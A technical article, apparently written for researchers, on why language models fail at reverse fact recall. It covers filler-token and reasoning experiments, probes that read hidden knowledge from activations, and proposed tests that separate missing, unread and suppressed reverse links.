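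Their experiments instead isolate two other effects. In one experiment, they replaced the thoughts of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, whose questions follow fixed templates. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length mattered. The benefit stopped growing beyond a certain length, about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified, and never matched that of real thinking.

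Filler text names no candidates, so a written search can't be the whole reason why thinking helps, though the model could still be searching inside the network. The researchers fixed the filler in advance, so the model couldn't write down a result and feed it back into its lower layers, as it can with real thoughts. The extra tokens gave it more positions at which to run lookups in parallel, which might help with a search over several candidates or with some other computation. The experiment measured only the answers, so it doesn't show which kind of computation the model ran.

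The other effect comes from the facts the model writes while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better with this list than with meaningless text of similar length. When they left thinking on but replaced the model's thoughts with the list, accuracy on EntityQuestions matched that of full thinking.

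In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could after listing the kings before him. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to write the month and day of a birth date before they could produce the year. In such cases, the model uses thinking to reconstruct the text that usually comes before the answer, then recalls the answer in the order it learned, so it doesn't need a reverse link.

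Some of the lists may also have turned recall into recognition. The researchers removed statements that connected the right answer to the question, but they left other mentions of the answer because the model might bring up a name in passing as part of remembering. If the right name was still on the list, the model could pick it out and check it like a multiple-choice option.

A model's failure to recall a fact with thinking doesn't prove that the fact is out of reach, either. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They conclude that such models don't reason their best by default when a question only requires recall, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to reason better on these questions. Better training might therefore enable GPT-5 to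 recall some of the 12% of facts that it had encoded but couldn't recall with thinking.

An experiment with invented facts could test whether a model answers reverse queries by searching through candidates or by using a stored reverse link. Researchers would train the model on facts in one order, then ask reverse queries and let it reason before answering. Some queries would have ten plausible answers and others 10,000. If the model searches, its accuracy should fall as the number of candidates grows, and the right name should usually appear in its reasoning, followed by the forward fact, before the model gives that name as its answer. If it uses a reverse link, the number of candidates should affect its accuracy much less.

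### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Multiple-choice questions can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't express, and so can its activations. An earlier study, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), compared what three open models could generate with what a probe could read from their activations. It used Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B, and about 1,700 questions whose answers were a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author.

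For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored each answer in several ways and measured knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have memorised the answers to these.

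For every model and relation, the probe ranked answers better than any output score did. On average, its value of *K* was 40% higher than the best output score's, though the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this gap hidden knowledge. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

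Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" close to zero. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98, but it did the same when asked about "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked both acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the others.

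So a model's weights can contain information that its answers don't reveal, even after very many attempts. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence that the fact is missing. But the probe, like a multiple-choice question, requires a proposed answer alongside the question. Suppose a model has learned from sentences that name a novelist before her book. Asked who wrote the book, it may fail to name her. Given her name, it can recall what she wrote, and its activations will reflect the match. The probe's result would then suggest hidden knowledge of the answer, although the model had stored only a link from the novelist to the book.

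The number of such cases in the study is unknown because nobody recorded the order in which the models read the facts. Taking the same measurements on Lin's celebrities could help. For a reverse query, researchers could train one probe on activations from the question alone and another on activations from the question with a proposed name. If only the second probe succeeded, its success would depend on the proposed name. A probe that could identify the right name from the question alone, on facts it had not been trained on, would be much stronger evidence for a reverse link, though there would still be the usual doubts about how much the probe had learned for itself.

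### Three models with the same wrong answer

Imagine three models that have all learned the invented fact that Orla Venn directed *Salt Road*, from sentences that put her name first. All three can name her film. Asked who directed *Salt Road*, all three give someone else's name, but for different reasons:

- The model without a link has nothing in its weights that leads from the film to Venn.
- The model with an unread link does have such a connection, but the question doesn't activate it.
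- The model that suppresses the answer works out Venn's name from the film, and its upper layers then push the name back down. Training against naming private individuals could have this effect, which is one reason why GPT-4's silence about celebrities' mothers was hard to interpret.

Their answers to the question are identical, so telling them apart takes other tests:

| Test | No link | Unread link | Suppressed answer |
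|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing her name from four options | Can pass by forward lookup | Can pass | Can pass, unless the suppression covers options too |
| Other cues that don't contain her name | Fails | Passes with some cues | Passes if the cue avoids the suppression |
| Reading the middle layers during the question | No trace of her | Probably no trace of her | Her name appears, then fades |
| Switching off the parts that lower her name | No effect | No effect | She becomes the answer |
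| Fine-tuning on reverse queries about other films | Still fails | May pass | May pass |

Multiple choice is the least useful of these tests, because all three models can pass it. Letting the model think first has the same drawback if it can list directors and check their films. If an edit to the forward fact leaves the reverse answer unchanged, that doesn't distinguish the three models either, since an inserted entry can be one-way whatever the model had stored before.

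Suppression is the easiest of the three to detect, at least in an open model. The logit lens could show Venn's name becoming likely in the middle layers and unlikely in the late ones, and disabling the components responsible should then make it likely again. Suppression might also give the name a lower output probability than a random name, but Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference between correct and random names in GPT-3.

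Researchers have more trouble distinguishing a missing link from one the model stores but cannot recall, because they can never try every cue. A successful cue is evidence of a stored link only if it leaves out both the director's name and any other fact that leads to her. Given "the director of *Salt Road*, who also made *Low Tide*", a model could answer from *Low Tide* alone. Calderon and colleagues' reverse queries often include such clues.

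Fine-tuning on other facts is a more systematic way to look for a stored link that a model fails to use. It can teach the model to use that kind of link without telling it anything about Venn. When Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models trained on varied biographies in this way, the models could recall forward facts about the held-out people but not reverse ones. This is expected if the models had no reverse links, but it would also happen if they had links that this fine-tuning couldn't make usable.

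Researchers could check how sensitive the tests are by first running them on models known to store the fact they fail to recall. The codebook model of Lampinen and colleagues is one candidate for the case where a fact is stored but not retrieved, since it could recite entries that it couldn't use to encode a message. For the case where a model suppresses the answer, researchers could train a network on a fact in both orders and then penalise it for giving the reverse answer. If a test failed to detect the link in these models, its failure to find one in another model would be weak evidence that the link was missing.

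With GPT-5 and other closed models, outside researchers can't read the middle layers or disable components. They can still vary the cues, remove the extra clues from reverse queries, and change how many candidates fit the question. Most of all, they would need facts whose order in the training data they know. They could get these by fine-tuning the model on invented facts, where the company allows it.
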